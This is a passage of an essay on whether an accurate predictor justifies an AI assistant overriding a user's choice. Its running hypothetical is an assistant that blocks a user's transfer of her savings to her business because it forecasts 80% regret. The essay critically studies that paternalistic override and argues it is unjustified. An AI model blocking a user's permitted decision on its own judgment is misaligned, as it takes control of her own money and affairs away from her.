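# Population-level accuracy and justified intervention in an individual life

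## From an accurate predictor to an overridden choice

A predictor is a rule or model that turns facts about a person into a forecast, often a probability. People test a predictor on a population by collecting its forecasts for many cases, waiting for the outcomes and counting how often the two agree. They then use it on one case at a time, to decide whether this patient needs the larger operation or this applicant gets the loan. Moving from the count to the decision requires several assumptions, and more when the decision is to stop an adult, for her own good, from doing what she has chosen, which philosophers call paternalism. AI assistants make this a practical problem because one system can now both produce the forecast and carry out the interference.

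Consider an AI assistant with access to a user's bank accounts. She instructs it to move her savings into a business she is starting. The assistant's predictor, trained on the records of many earlier users, gives an 80% chance that she will regret the move, and the assistant blocks the transfer. Suppose the predictor is accurate, so that among 100 users who had this score and went ahead, about 80 regretted it and about 20 did not. All 100 had the same score, so nobody can tell from it which group she would fall into.

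The case is invented, but current products come close to it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) to pay for purchases, with the user's approval and a security check every time. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that some bank customers have gone further and given personal agents access to their accounts without the bank's agreement. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four large US firms, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab, responded within a single week in October 2026. They said that outside agents may not move customers' money, though authorized connections can still read balances. The savings case reverses these controls, because there the agent restrains the person.

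Some researchers want assistants to do more than follow instructions. *Position* (2026) calls for language models optimized for users' long-run well-being instead of their satisfaction with the next reply, and acknowledges that it is hard to offer guidance without becoming paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, asks when, if ever, an AI system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of how her life goes later.

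### The argument and its hidden steps

The argument for blocking the transfer is that if a machine predicts a person's well-being better than she does, respecting her choice will sometimes lower her well-being, so the machine should sometimes override her.

The argument that accurate prediction justifies overriding a choice is a new version of an older one. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the general case: if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher of liberty, argued against such intervention on the grounds that each person knows her own circumstances far better than outsiders, who have only "general presumptions" that may well not fit her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses this side of Mill. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he holds that freedom of choice has epistemic foundations, meaning that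 it rests on who knows what. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay critical of Sunstein, warns that if the chooser should be left alone because she knows more than outsiders, the case for leaving her alone weakens once AI knows more than she does.

Neither work concludes that anyone should block the transfer. Sunstein favours AI that informs and steers people while leaving them a great deal of freedom to choose, and the essay holds that choosing matters because it develops a person's judgment. Still, Mill's phrase "general presumption" describes the 80% score rather well, because the score is a rate among earlier users.

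There is some evidence that such presumptions can be more accurate than a person's own guess. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date (25 students) and about an evaluation by their peers (88 students). The students predicted their own reactions more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event itself, though they believed the opposite. These were small experiments on events much less serious than a decision about one's savings. They also only compared forecasts with each other, and the more accurate forecast can still be poor.

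So suppose, for the sake of argument, that the machine does predict better than she does. The conclusion still needs five further claims, which the short version leaves out:

1. The score applies to her. The 80% is a rate among users who look like her on the facts the predictor takes in, and she belongs to other groups with other rates (the reference-class problem).
2. Enough of her future is predictable. Whether the business survives, and how she will feel about it in five years, depends partly on things that have not happened yet.
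3. Blocking the transfer helps her. The forecast concerns what happens if she goes ahead. If the assistant stops her she may be safer, or she may borrow the money on worse terms, or spend years wishing she had tried.
4. The expected gain exceeds the cost of error. If the assistant blocks all 100 users with her score, it also blocks the 20 or so who would have been glad they went ahead.
5. A gain of that kind permits interference. Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, will be inclined to accept this. Those who put respect for a person's decisions first can agree that she would be better off and still say that the decision was hers.

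The argument fails if any of the five claims is false. A better predictor would help with the fourth claim because it would make fewer errors. But even a perfect prediction of regret wouldn't show that blocking a transfer benefits the owner, or that benefiting her gives anyone a right to block it.

### What "accurate" can mean

People call a predictor accurate based on quite different measurements, which can diverge widely even on the same patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper uses data on 894 women and counts a woman as high risk if ADNEX gives her a probability of 10% or more.

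| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 79%. Sensitivity is the share of women with a malignant tumour whom the model flags, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of women with a benign tumour whom it does not flag, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have a malignant tumour, 414 of 578, or 72%.

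A company could truthfully advertise the 95% sensitivity, but a woman who has just been flagged needs the positive predictive value, which is 72%. Sensitivity is the share of women with the outcome who are flagged, and she does not know her outcome. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have the outcome. Even the 72% is an average over everyone above the threshold, where some women had a probability just over 10% and others had one close to 100%.

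Accuracy in the narrow sense is easy to inflate. If only 5 users in 100 would regret a certain kind of transfer, a rule that never flags anyone is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the five. Positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity and specificity stay the same if only the ratio of positive to negative cases changes. If ADNEX kept its sensitivity and specificity in a group of 1,000 women, of whom only 50 had a malignant tumour, it would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 339 women with benign tumours. Its positive predictive value would fall from 72% to about 12%.

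A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives 80%, the event happens in about 80% of them. ADNEX fell short of this, as Van Calster and colleagues count 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities add up to. But it ranked cases well. If one woman with a malignant tumour and one without are picked at random, the chance that ADNEX gives the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour is 0.91 (this figure is called the AUROC, or AUC). A predictor can have either property without the other. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking the same but make the probabilities useless. A predictor that gives every user the overall rate of regret is calibrated but cannot tell any two of them apart.

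The savings case assumes ordinary calibration, in which the predicted probability matches the observed rate among users with the same score. A stricter kind would require that match for every combination of the model's inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. So even a well-calibrated score of 80% may group together users whose rates differ a good deal.

For outcomes that come in degrees, such as satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10, researchers usually report a correlation or an R-squared. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. R-squared is the share of the variance in outcomes (their spread around the average, in squared units) that the forecasts account for. When researchers fit a straight line from forecast to outcome, R-squared is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.5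 gives an R-squared of 0.25. At that level, the typical error in a forecast for a single person is only about 13% smaller than it would be if researchers guessed the average for everybody.

Good ranking and calibration do not show that a model is fit to guide decisions, because neither accounts for the harm done by false positives and false negatives. Van Calster and colleagues make this point about surgery.

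### Soft and hard paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically toward another if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because it believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. Some blocks on transfers do not meet this definition. If the user had told the assistant last year to hold any large transfer, she would have consented to the block. If a bank stops a payment because the bank would bear the loss from fraud, it is protecting itself. In the savings case, the user did not ask for the block, and her own good is the only reason for it.

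Paternalists disagree about when such interference is legitimate. Soft paternalists accept it only when a choice is not fully informed or not fully voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force until she finds out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, she must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him.

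A high probability of regret does not show that a choice is uninformed or involuntary. The user may know that four in five people in her position regret the choice, and think the remaining chance is worth risking her savings. Or she may have no idea, or a swindler may be pressing her to pay by tonight. The score is 80% in all of these situations. A soft paternalist could treat it as a reason to check which situation she is in, but would have to allow the transfer if her decision turned out to be informed and voluntary. Only a hard paternalist could continue to block it after that.

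The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects only the means people choose to their own ends, from strong paternalism, which may correct the ends as well. This distinction matters for how the predictor defines "regret". The transfer may defeat the user's own purpose if she wants financial security above all. But if what she most wants is to have tried, counting lost money as regret means judging her life by someone else's purpose.

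### From advice to override

An assistant that expects harm can respond in many ways without blocking the user's choice. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, describes a similar range for "Choice Engines", tools that recommend options such as retirement plans. The mildest offers a menu. A moderately paternalistic one adds barriers, such as extra clicks or a question asking whether the user is sure. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan but the one it selects, or makes the others extremely hard to choose. Five steps are enough to cover the range in the savings case.

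| Intervention | What the assistant does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends keeping part of the savings back | Ignore it |
| Warning | Shows her the 80% figure and asks whether she is sure | Confirm and go ahead at once |
| Delay | Holds the transfer for two days | Go ahead after two days |
| Restriction | Sends only part of the money, or declines to send it and leaves her to use the bank's website | Go ahead in part, or by another route |
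| Override | Stops or reverses the whole transfer | Nothing, unless she can remove the assistant's control |

The lines between the steps are not sharp. Sunstein rightly puts forbidding a choice and making it exceedingly difficult in the same class, because a restriction is close to an override if the only way around it takes three weeks and requires a notary. Usage of "paternalism" also varies for the gentler steps. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, counts warnings and reminders as "libertarian paternalism", since they steer people and leave them free. But a plain, truthful warning hardly interferes with anyone's liberty, so on the stricter definition it is usually not paternalism. The argument about the better predictor has to justify the bottom row of the table. The 20 or so users who would have been glad of their decision can dismiss a mistaken warning in a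 few seconds, but a mistaken override takes the decision from them.

Public health has a similar, well-known scale. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethics tools for decision makers* describes a ladder of interventions that starts with doing nothing and rises in intrusiveness to removing choice altogether. *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling* gives compulsory isolation of patients with infectious diseases as an example of the top rung. Isolation protects other people. The user's new business poses no such risk to others, so anyone defending the override has to justify it by the benefit to her alone.

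*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield scale treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which some interventions increase it. The objection works well for advice and warnings, because a user who learns how often people like her regret such a move has more control over her decision. It is harder to apply to the override, which would have to increase her later freedom by more than it reduces her freedom now. Mill made roughly this argument against letting people contract into slavery. Losing one's savings also limits one's later choices, but people do recover from it and can start another business.

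## What a group's rate says about one of its members

The argument for blocking the transfer depends on the 80% score applying to the user, but she also belongs to groups with other rates. Each group is a possible reference class, a group whose observed rate can be used as the probability for one of its members. The reference-class problem is that the data do not show which group's rate applies to her.

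### Choosing the group

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. Every person or event has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) retells his example, in which someone wants to know the probability that John Smith, aged 50, will live to 61. The survival rate among men of 50 gives one answer. If Smith has consumption, the rate among consumptive Englishmen of 50 gives a lower one.

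Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher of science who gave the problem its name, proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well when each class is contained in the next. Consumptive Englishmen of 50 are a subset of men of 50, so an insurer with good records on both should use the rate for the consumptives.

The rule works less well as the classes get smaller. Twenty yes-or-no facts divide people into about a million types, so a company with a million past users would have, on average, one user of each type. The narrower rate becomes less trustworthy than the broader one long before classes get that small. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives an example. Suppose 70% to 80% of birds chirp, and all anyone knows about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. Read literally, the rule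 favours the magpie figure, which is nearly worthless. Requiring "reliable" statistics guards against this, but the rule doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for a closer match.

Choosing a group is harder when the groups overlap. Bacchus and colleagues imagine Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Of people with high cholesterol, 15% get heart disease, and of heavy smokers 9% do. Neither group contains the other, so the rule of using the narrowest group does not choose between them. Reichenbach's advice was to collect statistics on people with both traits. Until someone does, the two known rates do not determine the rate among heavy smokers with high cholesterol, which could be well above 15% or even, in principle, below 9%.

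People can also invent narrow classes to suit a purpose. Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But he also belongs to a narrower class, made up of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis, and almost nobody in that class has hepatitis. Some philosophers have tried to ban such artificial classes. Bacchus and colleagues object that the bans also exclude useful classes, and propose dropping the search for a single class. Their method treats every state of the world that fits the known facts as equally likely, and counts the share of those states in which Fred gets heart disease. This always uses all the information and gives an answer about Fred, but the answer depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, which no record of smokers supports.

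Courts have faced the same choice of which group to use. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) recounts the case of Charles Shonubi, a toll-booth operator from New Jersey caught at a New York airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on the total he had smuggled over possibly eight trips. A government statistician estimated that total from records of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. He could have used smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers living in New Jersey, or toll-booth operators, and each would have given a different estimate.

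### Individual probabilities

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability, not only frequentism, faces some version of the reference class problem. A frequentist has to say which series of cases supplies the frequency. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and someone has to decide how to divide them up. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence used. Propensity theorists take a probability to be a physical tendency, and they must specify what has the tendency: Smith, Smith with his illness, or the entire state of the world. Subjectivists take it to be a person's degree of belief. They can escape the problem by permitting any coherent set of beliefs, but then their theory gives no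 guidance on what to believe about Smith. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. He concludes that probability is fundamentally conditional. There is one probability that Smith reaches 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman of 50, and another given something else.

Hubert defends frequentism against part of this argument. He thinks a complete physical theory would settle the right frequency for a process like a series of coin tosses. He accepts that extracting such numbers is very hard in practice, and nobody can derive a user's chance of regret from the laws of physics.

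Chang and colleagues describe a useful distinction that the statistician Philip Dawid drew in 2017 between two views. The group-to-individual view starts with group rates. One picks a group and assigns its rate to the member, which immediately raises the reference-class problem. The individual-to-group view starts with a model that assigns each person a number, meant to be that person's own probability of the event. Nobody can check this individual probability directly, because each person has only one outcome, such as dying this year or surviving it. But one can average the numbers over a large group and compare the average with what happened. If the average is 10% and 30% of the group die, the model is wrong about at least one member.

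Machine learning mostly follows the individual-to-group view. The old difficulty takes a new form there, because several models can pass the same tests and still produce different numbers for the same person. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity.

### Two good models, two forecasts

Suppose that users who want to make a large transfer fall into four equally common types, depending on whether facts A and B are true of them. Fact A might be that the user has never run a business, and fact B that the transfer takes more than half of what she owns. One company's model uses only A, and another's uses only B.

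| Type of user | Share who regret the transfer | Forecast of the model using A | Forecast of the model using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| A only | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| B only | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Neither | 35% | 50% | 50% |

Half of all users have A, and their rate of regret is the average of 95% and 65%, or 80%. Among users without A, the rate is the average of 65% and 35%, or 50%. The same rates hold for B, so both models are calibrated. They are also equally accurate by the usual measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with regret counted as 1 and no regret as 0. Lower scores are better. Both models score 0.205, and a forecast of 65% for everybody would score 0.2275.

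Yet an A-only user gets 80% from the model that records A and 50% from the one that records B. An assistant that blocks transfers at 75% or above would stop her if its makers had recorded A and let her proceed if they had recorded B, though she is the same person in both cases. Using both facts would give 65%, but there are always further facts that a real company has not recorded or cannot use without leaving too few similar people to estimate a rate.

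Medicine has many real cases of risk models that perform about equally well across a group but give very different forecasts for individual patients. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews comparisons of clinical risk tools. In the best documented one, Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of the risk of death to 11,320 intensive care patients. The models were about equally good at ranking patients and about equally well calibrated, and their average forecasts differed by only one percentage point. Yet the two forecasts differed by more than 20 points for 19.8% of patients, and by between 10 and 20 points for another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

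The other comparisons that Stern collects show the same pattern, though less clearly, because the tools were not always equally good. Four models of death after a heart attack agreed poorly when researchers applied them to 40,830 patients. Two estimates of breast cancer risk had a correlation of only 0.55 among 491 women with a family history of the disease, and the researchers suggested that counsellors might do best to give a woman both. Such disagreement can change treatment. Chang and colleagues describe a comparison of three validated heart disease scores that doctors use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive it, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

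Six patients, three of whom will have a heart attack, are enough to illustrate Stern's explanation. A tool sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the attack, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine equally accurate ways to do this, and every patient is high-risk under some of them and low-risk under others. Stern infers that risk tools sort populations rather than measure a true risk within each patient. He thinks they remain useful for allocating resources, where the total matters, but that the case for using them on individual patients is weaker. Better tools don't necessarily help, because models that separate patients more sharply give more extreme forecasts and so can disagree more about the same patient.

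### Margins of error

Imprecision in a group's rate differs from disagreement between models, and a dispute about predicting violence shows how easily people confuse the two. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke examined two checklists that sort offenders into groups by how often similar offenders were violent again. They calculated margins of error for the groups' rates, then for a single offender by putting a sample size of one into the same formula. The margins for a single offender were so wide that they judged the forecasts virtually meaningless for individuals.

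In the savings case, if 80 of 100 past users regretted the transfer, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87% for the rate. Keeping the rate at 80% but reducing the sample size to one widens the interval to about 13% to 99%.

Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rightly replied in 2015 that the argument was seriously mistaken. A sample size of one would be appropriate if the company had estimated the rate from one person, but it used 100. Applying the estimate to one more person does not make it less precise. A forecast of 80%, rather than 0% or 100%, already reflects that she may or may not regret the transfer.

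But the reply fails for the A-only user. With a million past users, one model's 80% and the other's 50% would each have a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point, but her two forecasts would still differ by 30 points. More data of the same kind would make both groups' rates more precise without showing which group to put her in.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares forecasts with outcomes across a collection of groups, which may overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines a model as multicalibrated if, in every group in the collection, its average forecast is within a small tolerance of the observed rate.

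The method is to find a group whose average forecast differs from its actual rate, add the difference to each member's forecast, and repeat. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction. The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

Suppose the collection consists of four groups: users with A, users without A, users with B and users without B. The model using A is already right on average about the first two groups. Its forecasts for users with B average 65% (half get 80% and half get 50%), but 80% of them regret the transfer. Adding 15 points for everyone with B raises the forecast to 95% for users with both facts and to 65% for users with only B. The forecasts for users without B are 15 points too high, and subtracting 15 points lowers them to 65% for users with only A and 35% for users with neither fact.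 These two corrections give the right rate for every type of user and reduce the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.1825.

That success depends partly on the numbers in this example, where having A adds 30 points to the rate whether or not a user also has B. If the real rates were instead 80% for each of the first three types and 20% for users with neither fact, the rates in the four groups would be the same as before. The same two corrections would follow, and the model would again end with 95%, 65%, 65% and 35%. It would pass every test in the collection but be off by 15 points for every user.

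One can catch that mistake by adding more groups, such as the A-only users, or everyone to whom the model gives 95%. This is easy with two facts, but with 20 there are again a million types. Multicalibration is attractive because the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But that amount also grows as the rarest group gets smaller, so the guarantee covers many large groups and offers little for small ones. A model that was right about every possible group, including groups of one person, would have to be right about each individual. Testing that would require many outcomes for each person, and each person has only one.

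### Reconciling two models

When two models give different predictions for some people, those people form a group worth checking. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) builds a procedure called Reconcile on this idea.

1. Collect everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Separate the people for whom the first model's forecast is higher from those for whom the second model's is higher.
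2. In each of these two groups, compare both models' average forecasts with the observed rate. The averages differ from each other by more than the tolerance, so at least one must miss the observed rate by more than half the tolerance.
3. Find the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and correct it by adding the difference to that model's forecasts for that group.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of people.

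In the four-type example, let the tolerance be 10 points and the permitted share 5% of users. The models' forecasts disagree for A-only and B-only users. Each model is off by 15 points in both groups, so the errors are equal and the order of correction doesn't matter. The table lists the forecasts for users with both facts, A only, B only and neither, in that order.

| Correction | Model using A | Model using B |
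|---|---|---|
| Start | 80, 80, 50, 50 | 80, 50, 80, 50 |
| First model, A-only users: subtract 15 | 80, 65, 50, 50 | 80, 50, 80, 50 |
| Second model, A-only users: add 15 | 80, 65, 50, 50 | 80, 65, 80, 50 |
| First model, B-only users: add 15 | 80, 65, 65, 50 | 80, 65, 80, 50 |
| Second model, B-only users: subtract 15 | 80, 65, 65, 50 | 80, 65, 65, 50 |

Both models now give the A-only user 65%, which is the rate among users who match her on both facts. An assistant that blocks at 75% would let her transfer go ahead, whichever company made the assistant. Both Brier scores have fallen from 0.205 to about 0.194.

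Roth and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends after a limited number of corrections, that every correction makes a model more accurate, and that the final models nearly agree about nearly everyone. So if two equally accurate models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. In their view, predictive multiplicity comes from confining models to a fixed type, such as a decision tree of limited depth. In the example, each company had confined itself to one fact.

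Roth and Tolbert work out a case in which a modest amount of data, on the order of 34,000 records, should be enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other for 95% of people, no matter how many facts the models use. Neither model can have trained on those records, and the parties must agree that they are a fair sample of the population. The parties must also agree on how to define the outcome, because two companies that define regret differently could each be right under their own definition.

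In the final row of the table, the models agree perfectly. They give 80% to users with both facts, 95% of whom regret the transfer, and 50% to users with neither, 35% of whom regret it. The models agreed about these users from the start, so the procedure never adjusted their predictions. The models are also no longer calibrated, because 95% of the users who now receive 80% regret the transfer. Adding the groups of disagreement to the collection used for multicalibration, as Roth and Tolbert suggest, makes the predictions match the actual rates in all four groups.

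Even then, the models may be far from the truth about an A-only user. Suppose neither company has recorded a third fact, C. A-only users with C regret the transfer at a rate of 90%, and those without C at 40%. If the two subgroups are equally large, the rate for all A-only users is still 65%. Both models give 65%, and checking them against every group in the collection finds no error. A company that learned about C could use it to contest the agreed forecast, and the procedure would then make both models more accurate. Until then, the models will agree because both lack C.

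Roth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and illustrate it with rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked half of all days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the others. Records of rain would look the same in both worlds. A forecaster who had God's list could show that the 50% forecast was inferior by predicting better, but if nobody has the list, everyone can agree on 50% for a day when rain is certain. Agreement between models therefore does not show how much of a user's future is settled in advance in this way, and how much would stay uncertain whatever anyone recorded.

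The models may still disagree about a person when the procedure stops. Roth and colleagues call this person Kasey. If the models agree about 99% of people and Kasey belongs to the other 1%, the guarantee does not help him. Roth and colleagues answer that people in his position are few enough for special treatment. A panel of experts could look at his case, or he could get the benefit of the doubt, meaning the forecast most favourable to him. For an assistant that blocks transfers, the benefit of the doubt would mean letting the transfer through whenever one of its best models puts the user below the threshold. This rule is sensible, but it helps only people whose forecasts visibly conflict, which would not include the A-only user with the unrecorded fact C.

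Roth and Tolbert accept the general point. They claim that making many predictions at once eases the reference-class problem, since arbitrary choices need not add up to widespread disagreement between models. They call the version for a single person the individual reference-class problem, and say that statistical tools cannot solve it.

### Ranges with guaranteed coverage

A company could also report a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into ranges with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a model predicts how satisfied users will be with their lives a year after a large transfer, on a scale from 0 to 10. The company sets aside 999 past users whose records it didn't use to train the model. It measures how far off the forecast was for each of them, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 900th. If that error is 2 points, the range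 for a new user is her forecast plus or minus 2 points.

The guarantee comes from ranking all 1,000 errors by size. If the new user comes from the same population as the 999, her error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest past error. This holds even if the model is poor, because its larger errors produce wider ranges.

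However, the 90% is an average over all potential users. Suppose four in five users have steady incomes, and the range contains the outcome for 99% of them. The rest have volatile incomes, and the range contains the outcome for only 54% of them. Four fifths of 99% plus one fifth of 54% is 90%, so the company has kept its promise. But a user with a volatile income has received a "90% range" that contains the outcome only about half the time for people like her.

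The company could calculate separate ranges for steady and volatile incomes, so that the 90% rate held within each group. It would then have to decide which groups deserve separate ranges, which is the reference-class problem again. It can't calculate separate ranges for every combination of facts, because most combinations have no past errors to rank. Without further assumptions about how alike similar people are, any range guaranteed for each exact combination would be too wide to be useful.

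### Is there a real problem?

Since every remedy involves choosing groups, it matters what a score is supposed to tell us about the person who receives it. Writers on fairness in algorithms often favour calibration within groups, such as men and women, because they think a score then "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this is a mistake about reference classes. A person belongs to many groups, and calibration within one of them doesn't determine what the score means for her.

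The model using A illustrates Hu's point. It is calibrated within both groups defined by A, but among users it scores at 80%, 95% of those with B regret the transfer, compared with 65% of those without B. Someone who knew about B would therefore interpret the same score differently for the two groups. Hu adds that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group, since for any other predictor one can form the group of people it got wrong. That example is a little unfair, because nobody can identify the group's members before the outcomes are known, and multicalibration is deliberately limited to groups identifiable in advance. But the objection doesn't depend on that example. B is an ordinary fact that a company could easily have recorded, and calibration within the groups defined by A did not reveal that it mattered.

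In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) instead argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method. Somebody decides which facts about a situation to keep, and a rule turns those facts into a number. This is true even of casino odds. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used extra information to predict roulette better than the standard odds do. He concludes that methods can't be judged by how close they come to a true probability, because there isn't one. They can only be more or less useful, and a person should choose one that is calibrated on the sets of cases she cares about.

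Höltgen applies this to Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Dawid had asked whether she was right to think of it as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, provided she understood that the figure depended on a model, as all probabilities do.

He also shows why calibrated forecasts are useful. Someone who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this threshold will serve her better over many days than any other, even though she never knows in advance which days will be wet. The argument applies only when the stakes stay the same over a long series of days and she experiences all the outcomes herself.

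Hu and Höltgen reach different conclusions, but neither thinks that 80% is a property of the user that the model has detected. Hu holds that anyone who treats the score as the user's own must justify the choice of group behind it, and Höltgen replies that the forecast's purpose justifies that choice. This works well if the forecaster and the person affected have the same purpose, as they do in the umbrella example, but they may not when the assistant overrides a user. The company running the assistant can use calibrated forecasts to estimate how many blocked users, across thousands of transfers, would have regretted going ahead, while the user is concerned with a single transfer of her life savings.

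Höltgen concedes that this is the hard case. When someone faces only a few grave decisions, such as a choice of treatment for breast cancer, he thinks we can't assume that the forecasts will be calibrated on so small a set. A good record is still some reason, though perhaps a weak one, to trust the next forecast, and he suggests that it may be sensible to be more cautious about risk here than in a long series of small decisions. He notes that this puts doctors and patients in different positions, and likewise the people who make algorithmic predictions and the people who live with them. An assistant's makers might want calibration among all customers with large balances, because those customers' transfers produce the most complaints. The user might want it among people who have already run a business, because she has. Höltgen's account lets each of them choose a method to suit their own purpose,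 but it contains no reason why the makers' choice should decide what happens to her money.

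## How much of a person's future cannot be predicted

The forecast would still be uncertain after settling on a reference class. Two users can match on every fact the assistant has recorded and still feel differently about the same kind of transfer five years later. However good the model is, it has to give both the same forecast.

### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people who share all the recorded facts "observationally identical", and use the idea to divide the error of any predictor into two parts. If the aim is the smallest possible average squared error, the best forecast for a group of observationally identical people is the group's average outcome. A forecast can miss because the person differs from that average, which produces irreducible error, or because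 the model has misjudged the average, which produces learning error. In symbols:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the set of recorded facts, f(X) is the model's forecast, and E is the average over the population and over the samples the model might have learned from. The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the variance in outcomes among people with the same recorded facts, averaged over all such groups. The last term is the learning error, the average squared gap between the forecast and the group's true average. The two terms sum exactly to the expected squared error because, within each group, deviations above and below the average cancel out.

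Suppose 80% of the users who match on every recorded fact regret the transfer. A model that forecasts 80% has an average squared error (its Brier score) of 0.16, all of it irreducible. A model that forecasts 70% has an error of 0.17, and the extra 0.01 is learning error. More records of the same kind could remove the 0.01 but not the 0.16.

Machine-learning researchers similarly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain with unlimited data and a perfect model, given the facts the model is allowed to use. Epistemic uncertainty is what more data or a better model would remove. By these definitions, irreducible error reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and learning error reflects epistemic uncertainty.

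### What an R-squared means for one person

An R-squared of 0.2 means that a model's squared error is 20% smaller than the squared error from predicting the average for everybody. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, so the model's typical error is about 89% as large as the typical error from predicting the average. If people's satisfaction with life typically differs from the average by 2 points on a 10-point scale, the model's forecasts will typically be off by about 1.8 points.

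| R-squared | Typical error, compared with guessing the average | Chance of picking the higher of two people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 57% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 65% |
| 0.36 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 83% |

The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher forecast also has the higher outcome, assuming that forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. An accuracy of 65% could be very useful to an agency deciding which 1,000 of 10,000 families to offer help, but it is much less useful for answering a question about one family.

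### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) investigated how accurately anyone could predict the course of a life from good data. They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born around 2000 in large US cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. This produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine.

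The organizers then held a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to predict six outcomes when the children were 15. These were the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, eviction from the home, material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills, a layoff for the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families, built models and submitted predictions for the rest. The organizers received valid submissions from 160 teams, many of which used machine-learning methods rare in social science.

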